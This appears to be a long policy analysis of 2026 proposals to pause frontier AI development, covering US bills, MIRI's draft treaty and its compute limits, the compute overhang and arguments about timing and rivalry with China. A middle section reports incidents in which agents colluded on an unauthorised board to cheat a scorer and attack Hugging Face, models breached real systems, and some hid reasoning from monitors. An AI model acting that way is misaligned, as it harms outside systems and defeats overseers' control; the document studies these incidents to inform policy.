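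Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The ban applies to any "person or entity". American courts usually assume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, so the final text should specify whether the ban binds the military.

Some employees of the leading companies support the bill. In *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

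### Senator Slotkin's three pauses

In December 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her plan also contains an AI Bill of Rights (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*).

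Slotkin (2026) proposes a joint committee of the House and Senate with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. However, a committee can only draft laws for both chambers to vote on. The atomic energy committee was unusually powerful because nearly all nuclear legislation went through it. Its members became knowledgeable, but critics thought they were too eager to promote nuclear power, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. An AI committee could write clearer triggers than a busy legislature, but would face a similar risk of becoming too close to the industry.

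| Text | What stops | Trigger | When it ends | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training | "More powerful than GPT-4" | After at least six months | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | None |
| Data center bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centers | AI "at scale", or over 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment | New laws meet the conditions and expressly end the halt | Inspections and loss of future permits |
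| Sanders–Casar pause, September 2026 | Developing advanced AI | "Advanced" AI | The new department has rules and a review process | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Matches or exceeds human abilities, could disempower humanity, or shows precursor characteristics | No planned end | Same as for the pause |
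| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models | When the danger has passed, perhaps after decades | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft articles for a treaty led by the United States and China. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day, but either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

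The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs that many operations in about seven hours. Further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect would be capped at 10^23 FLOP.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to show the Technical Body all its code and training data, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the data center, so a company training a medium-sized model in Texas would need a Chinese official's signature. The Technical Body could also examine checkpoints and stop a run if the model showed worrying abilities.

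Anyone could train a model without permission if the run used less than 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s. At the 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision used earlier, it would take about 18 days, and a run at the prohibited level would take about five years on the same chips.

This calculation is why the agreement would require registration of every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast enough connections between them or worked together on the same task. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would have to be registered.

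Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the Technical Body a list of chips, with serial numbers where available. The country would update the list every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. A chip reported broken would still count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

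Better algorithms could make a limit on compute ineffective, so the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also limit research. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's 10^26 FLOP models in a little over four years. The agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on new ways to train frontier models. It would also prohibit research that makes the agreement harder to verify, presumably including methods for spreading one training run across many small clusters.

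The drafters admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the ban narrow outside AI but accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within the field. Such a ban would limit what scientists may study and publish, and the same mathematical idea might improve both a frontier model and a medical scanner.

The agreement would let people keep using existing models. The Technical Body could also permit safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe, even if these needed runs above 10^24 FLOP. Unlike the American bills, the agreement expressly binds governments as well as companies.

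Under the draft, any AI development that exceeds the limits without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers wouldn't have to prove what the developer intended. A country that discovered an illegal training run would have to report it and stop it, and the run could resume only with the Technical Body's approval.

If a country refused to comply, the others would start with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. They could then take "Protective Actions" to disrupt or slow its AI project, after a dispute-resolution process meant to prevent unnecessary intervention. This leaves room for sabotage or military force. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could also face action if they came close to building superintelligence.

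Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building between countries and add restrictions over time, as arms-control negotiators have often done. This makes the first steps more acceptable, but companies would meanwhile install more chips that inspectors would later have to find. They also warn that if somebody trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, the agreement would have to control inference as well.

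The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include several years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), expert agreement on the methods, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Because the Executive Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place even if the other wanted to end it.

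The veto could also weaken the limits. If a new algorithm made 10^24 FLOP dangerous, the Technical Body's director could lower the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

### An existing model with further training

Suppose a company wants to use reinforcement learning to improve the coding ability of a model it has already trained with 10^26 FLOP. The 2023 letter would cover this training if the result were more powerful than GPT-4, although the company might call it an update to an old system. The data center bill would allow the training on existing chips.

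Whether the Sanders–Casar pause would cover an update to a model would depend on whether the update counts as "advanced AI development". The ban on superintelligence could apply even before the company began the update, because it covers a system that somebody could easily modify to reach human-level capability. That wording prevents a company from stopping just short of the limit and letting customers modify the system to cross it, but a court would also have to judge a model by how people might modify it.

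MIRI's draft is more exact. Its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), so the update could use at most 10^23 FLOP, or 0.1% of the compute in the original run. The cluster can do that in 42 minutes. But the limits apply to each run, and Article IV has no express rule for adding runs together. A company could try to split a large update into many runs just below 10^22 FLOP, each lasting about four minutes and needing no approval. Inspectors monitoring the chips might notice the pattern, but they would have a stronger case if the limit covered all training on the same model over, say, a year.

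None of these texts would prevent every improvement. MIRI's definition excludes prompting because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. A company could therefore write better instructions for the model, connect it to new software or give it more time to work on each answer.

### A system that already meets the definition

OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his superintelligence bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that roughly matches humans at most intellectual tasks, while superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them.

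The sponsors' summary uses the words "match or exceed", whereas the Associated Press describes the bill as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability. If matching is enough, a prosecutor could quote Brockman as evidence that OpenAI's product was illegal from the day the law took effect. The department might then have to supervise its destruction, even though people were using it at work. If only exceeding counts, OpenAI could reply that Astra still did worse than people at some tasks. Even then, the bill would need to specify which people, because a model may be better than the average adult at most tasks and worse than the best specialist at each of them.

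The precursor characteristics make the problem larger because, read literally, the bill would ban many models that companies already sell. Current chatbots can write convincing lies on request, which is arguably a capacity to deceive humans. Coding agents can edit the software that controls them, which might count as modifying their own functions. The sponsors could avoid this by setting a measurable threshold for each ability, such as a success rate in a test with human volunteers, or by giving companies time to bring existing models into compliance.

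MIRI's draft avoids most arguments about definitions because it sets its limits in operations and chips. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, which would be impossible to test safely, but inspectors could act on the size of the training run instead. The disadvantage is that a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal without an exemption, while a dangerous one trained with less might be legal.

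### A pause that waits for an agency

The Sanders–Casar pause has no fixed end date. If Congress passed the bill but failed to fund the department, or the Senate refused to confirm a secretary, the department could not issue rules and the pause would continue. Even a company that had met every existing safety standard would have nobody to approve its application. It would also be unclear who had to stop, because the secretary is supposed to decide what counts as "advanced" AI and the pause would begin before there was a secretary.

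A moratorium that ends only when a condition is met can last a very long time. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven technology for permanently disposing of their most radioactive waste. The government never did, and the prohibition was still in force nearly 50 years later. Supporters of nuclear power regard this as a ban in disguise, while opponents think it right to wait until the waste problem is solved.

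A president who opposed the pause could end it too early by appointing a secretary who quickly issued weak rules and set up a review process that approved every application. That would meet the condition in the summary, which requires rules and reviews to exist but doesn't require proof that AI has become safer. The president could also dismiss a secretary who resisted.

Congress could combine an end date with a safety condition. For example, the pause might last 18 months and end earlier only if an independent panel found that developers could reliably detect and prevent certain dangerous behaviour. Extending it would require another vote. Companies would know the longest they might have to wait without a new vote, but supporters of a pause would risk a deadlocked Congress letting it expire before anyone had solved the safety problem.

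### Stopping training, construction or chips

A halt to training takes effect at once. A company can stop a run at its latest checkpoint, and people can keep using existing models. But officials have to distinguish training from other computation in data centers, and the company could resume within hours of the pause ending.

Data center construction is much easier to observe than training. Local officials already issue building permits, and neighbors can see a site that covers several football fields. But a construction halt would affect AI more slowly, because existing data centers would keep working. The leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could in principle more than double their capacity by renting or buying from others, without building anything. A halt would mostly limit how large training runs could become several years later. It would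 also restrict data centers that only run existing models for hospitals and businesses.

A halt to chip production would involve only a few companies, and the world's stock would shrink as old chips failed. Scher and colleagues considered the stronger option of decommissioning existing chips and the factories that supply them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries much longer to respond. Scher and colleagues chose monitored facilities instead because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI and thought governments would be more likely to accept that plan.

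Slotkin's chip proposal has a different purpose, because it would stop sales to China but let American companies keep buying. By itself, it would slow China without affecting the largest American training runs. It could also help preserve the American lead while her proposed pause on advanced models held back American companies. But it might make China less willing to join the kind of agreement MIRI proposes, in which each side gives up something and inspects the other.

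### Congress and public opinion

None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September the Associated Press described the superintelligence bill as unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree even on narrower AI rules. Republicans lose their Senate majority in January 2027, but Trump remains president, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Roll Call quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He has also told the United Nations that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

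A construction halt may have a better chance of attracting Republicans. Senator Hawley called for a data center moratorium after the midterm elections and urged his party to act before it lost the majority, according to Newsweek. Residents near data centers complain about electricity bills, pollution, noise and secret deals with local governments. In February Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would make data centers use their own power sources so that households didn't pay for the extra demand. If Congress solved that problem, some voters would no longer have a reason to support a moratorium, even if frontier models had become more dangerous.

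Many politicians who worry about AI prefer milder measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

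Polls show that Americans distrust the AI industry, but give less evidence of whether they want it to stop. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. "Guardrails" might mean a published safety report, a licence or a complete ban to different respondents, so the 91% can't all count as supporters of a moratorium.

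In April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of profound risks to society, then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 69% supported it. The question gave the leaders' reasons but no opposing argument, and "some kinds" let people imagine a pause that would not affect the products they used. It also specified six months, so the result is weak evidence about support for a halt that could last decades.

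## Whether a pause buys useful time

A pause could have wide public support and still leave the world no safer when training resumed. Its supporters also want very different lengths of time. According to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training at a conference in November 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a worldwide ban of unlimited duration. Most versions of the argument rely on four premises:

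1. More capable models carry a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Present methods cannot reliably control them.
3. Safety research and institutions can improve during a halt.
4. The halt costs less than the risk it removes.

Someone who accepts that the models are dangerous and hard to control can still reject a pause, because researchers might waste the time or the delay might cause too many deaths.

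### The risk from more capable models

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the claims behind the AI employees' open letter of July 2026. IFP describes three main dangers if AI takes over most AI research and progress speeds up. Attackers could gain new biological or cyber capabilities before defences exist. Companies could lose control of their models. A company could also keep internal models so far ahead of the public ones that it gained great economic or political power. Some evidence already exists, since current models can design working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. IFP considers the larger risks plausible but hard to evaluate.

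It also found mixed evidence that progress was accelerating, because Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August. METR's November finding about Anthropic's models has since strengthened the evidence that progress is accelerating.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of catastrophe, but the premise doesn't depend on a precise one. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

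Amodei rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks developers and governments can make the risks very small through careful training, testing and safeguards. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Even if Amodei is right, this doesn't count against a pause, because pausing is one of the choices that could reduce the risk. Amodei himself says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

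A better objection to a pause is that it removes only the risk from models not yet trained. Criminals could still use existing models, and the pause would delay stronger ones that might have helped defend against them.

### What happened in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what followed. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records.

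Greenblatt (2026) summarises how an agent that had concluded it could not solve its task without cheating set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 other agents posted on it within a few hours. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate test environments, used the board to help one another cheat. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make those answers look legitimate. Some deliberately ended their own attempts at the task in order to collect information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked.

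The agents tried to fool the scoring software but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went, and nearly all their data came from a single week. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May. The company published its own findings on the same day as METR, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

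Anthropic found four incidents of its own, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and considered them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. It withdrew that assessment in September after a longer investigation.

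Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The other is recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when this could do harm. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. But when researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

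Among the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in any of the four incidents.

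British government testers have reported similar behaviour. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, most by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Evidence about the newest models comes mainly from anonymous employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said recent models had become "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety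 requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Without access to the test results or the models, outsiders can't tell how often these failures occur.

### Poor test security or uncontrollable models?

One reading of the incidents is that the companies ran dangerous tests carelessly. They had asked the models to attack computers, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards its public products have. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four of its incidents. Its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, and the filters on one public model would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in depth. If this reading is right, governments could require better isolation and monitoring without stopping anyone from training a model.

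This explains Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Safeguards can also fail because of the model's behaviour. One set of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

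Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. When Anthropic later recreated the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The improvement suggests that better training helps, but 30% is far from reliable control. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

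A company that runs many agents needs a very low rate of misconduct. If one agent in 100 were willing to break the rules, a group of 1,200 would contain about 12 such agents. In July, a single agent's message was enough to start the collaboration.

The incidents therefore support the claim that developers can't yet reliably control their models. They don't show that control is impossible, and better security would have prevented at least some of the damage. The case for stopping training depends more on what happens as models improve. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", after which many current safety methods would stop working. This is a prediction, but if it is correct, the companies would be poorly placed to find that out by accident.

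### Does safety research need stronger models?

During a halt, researchers could study existing models, including unreleased ones, and much of that work remains to be done. Anthropic's staff investigated biased reasoning by rereading transcripts, changing the evidence given to the models and examining activity inside their networks. None of these methods required a more capable model, and the staff still could not find a single root cause.

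Some of the work requires training, however. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. MIRI's draft agreement would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, so larger experiments of this kind would need an exemption. The exemption would have to be narrow, because a training run that makes a model better behaved could also make it better at coding.

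The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) for pausing later, once developers have a system capable of becoming AGI. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fairly fast progress and then diminishing returns. A pause before then would use up time when researchers have only weaker predecessors to study.

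This is a reasonable objection to a long halt today, though the stages come from Bostrom's assumptions, not measurements. It also requires companies to recognise the right moment and stop before they use the system widely. Mills's sources say the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, but are far more powerful than the public ones. If those sources are right about how hard the models are to control, researchers may already have plenty of useful material.

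### How much time different halts would gain

Pausing only one stage of development may buy very little time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Researchers can keep improving their methods while the company uses its chips for other work. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates how long the capabilities are postponed.

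Keeping new models out of AI research for a while would have more effect. Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period for each new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide ranges of outcomes, and they assume companies apply the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.

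He doubts that even this would be enough, since he thinks people will need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. His group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating with China. If he is right about the research, the six-month pause the 2023 letter requested would have been far too short.

Governments work slowly too, as the FDA's eight-year delay in setting standards for drug studies showed. IFP recommends giving the Commerce Department's testing center at least $84 million a year, more than five times its present funding, and building a data center to demonstrate verification. Officials could start on both without a pause. A pause would give them more time before the next generation of models, but they would still need the money and staff.

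A pause also helps only if companies use the time well. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It introduced new safety practices and released the model on 3 September. This shows a company can slow down for a specific reason and resume within weeks. But OpenAI alone judged whether it was ready to release the model, as with the companies' earlier promises to stop.

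### Conditions that developers could meet

Security conditions are the easiest to check. A government could require outside inspectors to confirm that test environments are isolated, that monitors catch replays of the 2026 incidents and that thieves can't easily copy the model's weights. Companies could probably meet these conditions within months, but doing so wouldn't make the model itself safe.

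Conditions about behaviour are harder to set. A regulator might require that a model's harmful actions occur in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated exercises. Testers could measure that rate, but models might still recognise the tests and behave differently in them.

Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing catastrophe. Under that assumption, a system with a 10% risk would pass five independent tests in a row 59% of the time, and a system with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. The tests would be good at catching extremely dangerous systems but would not reliably distinguish between these two. Bostrom proposes adjusting the length of a pause as results come in, so that repeated failures extend it.

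A government could instead ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular model is safe enough to train or use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls a well-run safety-case system ideal, because companies could advance whenever they had a strong case. It also warns that risk assessment is subjective and that malicious or incompetent officials could misuse the system.

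The broadest conditions for ending a pause, such as scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe, may never be met. Supporters of a long ban can accept that, since they would rather have no superintelligence than an unsafe one. But anyone who wants a temporary pause needs conditions that a developer could satisfy and an inspector could check.

### The compute overhang

A pause on large training runs doesn't by itself stop companies from buying chips or finding better methods. The resulting compute overhang could let them train a much more capable model as soon as the pause ended.

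Suppose the available computing capacity doubles every six months, close to the growth that Epoch AI measured at the largest single site. It then rises fourfold in a year. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, which is at the high end of recent estimates. Effective compute combines the two:

4 × 6 = 24

After a one-year pause, a company could use 24 times as much effective compute as before. Its 29-day training run would grow from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 actual operations, and better methods would make those equivalent to 2.4 × 10^27 operations with the old methods. After a two-year pause, the company could use 576 times as much effective compute.

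| What happens during a one-year pause | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Effective compute at restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor research restricted | 4× | 6× | 24× |
| Research slowed, so efficiency only triples | 4× | 3× | 12× |
| Chip growth slowed to one doubling | 2× | 6× | 12× |
| No additional chips | 1× | 6× | 6× |
| No gains in efficiency | 4× | 1× | 4× |
| Neither grows | 1× | 1× | 1× |

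Banning new data centers would not guarantee the sixfold result. If a leading developer doubled its share of existing capacity by renting from others, the multiple would rise from six to 12. Stopping efficiency research completely would be even harder, because a useful idea may need only a whiteboard and a small experiment.

The figure of 24 overstates the harm of a pause. Without one, companies would have reached the same level of effective compute by the same date. The pause removes the series of weaker models in between, which would have revealed new problems while the consequences were smaller. For example, OpenAI learned something about groups of agents from the July incident that it might otherwise have learned from a much more capable model.

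The pause would also slow growth somewhat. Companies that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, though they would still need them for inference. Researchers would have fewer large runs to test ideas on and no stronger models to help them.

Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the pause in stages. If they allowed effective compute to double every two months, with safety tests after each step, companies would take about nine months to work through the 24-fold increase, and longer to catch up with growth since the restart. Officials would have to measure efficiency improvements as well as count chips.

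A very long pause creates a different problem, because training could become efficient enough to need only a few chips. If efficiency improved sixfold every year for five years, a run that now takes 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.3 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s could complete it in a little over three weeks. Nobody knows whether efficiency would keep improving at that rate. MIRI's limits on research are meant to prevent such improvement.

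### Lives lost while waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a pause delays such cures, people will die whom those cures would have saved.

About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent every one of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

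The delay to medicine would probably be shorter than the pause, because scientists could keep using existing models and new drugs would still need trials and factories. IFP suggests moving chips and staff from the riskiest AI research to applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A data center that stops training can run current models for hospitals and businesses, so its owner would not lose the full value of the chips, but the economy would still lose whatever stronger models could have added.

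Bostrom starts with longer lives and reaches a much more impatient conclusion. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk surgery. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that medicine developed with its help could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

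(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. But if superintelligence would raise the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit falls to 33%. The inequality also compares only launching now with never launching, and leaves out the third choice of a temporary pause.

For that choice, Bostrom calculates the best delay in years:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial chance of catastrophe and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual risk of death is m₀, or 1/40, before superintelligence and m₁, or 1/1,400, after a successful launch. If p is 20% and research halves the chance of catastrophe each year, the best delay is about 2.6 years, by which time that chance has fallen to 3.4%. If research cuts it by 90% a year, the best delay is 15 months. At 10% a year the best delay is eight months, and at 5% it is zero because waiting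 gains too little. Even under these assumptions, then, a strong case for waiting depends on productive safety research.

The formula overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that everyone has a 1/40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the number Bostrom cites. Using the actual death rate lengthens the 2.6-year delay in the example to a little over four years. Bostrom also accepts that the best delay could be much longer if other medical advances were about to slow ageing.

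His broader advice is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly objects that the analysis ignores future generations and misrepresents what living people want, since few would accept a large chance of everyone's death in exchange for a chance at centuries of life. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before they build superintelligence.

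The omission of future generations affects the result most. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction and future people count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves future people out, and Bostrom said in the online discussion of the paper that he would not endorse its perspective all things considered. The demand for consent is harder to apply, because people who are dying now have not consented to a delay either. But it is a good reason not to let a few companies decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable.

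### Entrenched leaders and state power

A pause would also affect who controls AI. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a new company could not legally repeat the 10^26 run that produced an established competitor's model, while the competitor could keep selling that model throughout the pause. A limit set at the current frontier would have nearly the opposite effect, because rivals could catch up while the leader had to wait.

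Leading companies also have unreleased models. If a pause covered training but not internal use, they could keep the advantages of these models to themselves, one of the dangers IFP describes. Limiting internal use would reduce that advantage but require closer supervision.

According to Constantin, Max Hodak, founder of the brain-implant company Science, said at the panel with Hendrycks that a training ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". Bostrom also warns that enforcement could push the world toward totalitarianism. He adds that a national security exemption could move AI into military projects, with less public oversight and a greater risk of coups.

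The amount of surveillance a pause needs depends on its scope. Governments already control nuclear materials without watching everyone, and inspecting a few large data centers would be a similar task. Registering every group of more than 16 H100 chips and restricting research would require monitoring universities and small companies too. A longer pause would probably need more surveillance, since better methods would let people train dangerous models on fewer chips.

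Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer more attractive than one imposed by government. The developer could use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions without creating new state powers, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. That limit makes abuse less likely but also keeps the pause short. Bostrom estimates the lead at a few months, much less than the years Lifland thinks researchers need.

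## What rivals do when one side stops

Bostrom's voluntary pause ends when a competitor catches up, and governments worry that a pause would likewise let other countries catch up. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call. On this view, a country that stops alone loses its lead without making anyone safer, because its rival builds the dangerous model anyway. Whether this is right depends largely on how long the leader can pause before its rival catches up, and on whether either side could detect cheating in time to respond.

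### Why each side prefers to continue

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that each choose whether to pause or advance. Each values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at a further 4, and they would share that control equally if both paused or both advanced. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

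If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives the other payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 each | Country 0.6, rival 3.2 |
| **Country advances** | Country 3.2, rival 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance, but each does better by advancing whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, and if the rival advances, it raises the payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. Without an agreement, both therefore advance and get 1.0.

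The dilemma depends on the value of control. With Gan's other numbers, advancing while a rival pauses is worthwhile only if control is worth more than twice as much as survival. MIRI expects that nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods, so the value of control would be zero. The payoff would then be 0.7 or 0.6 for pausing, depending on what the rival did, and zero or less for advancing. A government that accepted MIRI's view would stop even if its rival didn't. Trump assumes the opposite, that whoever gets superintelligence first wins.

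### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan's follower advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

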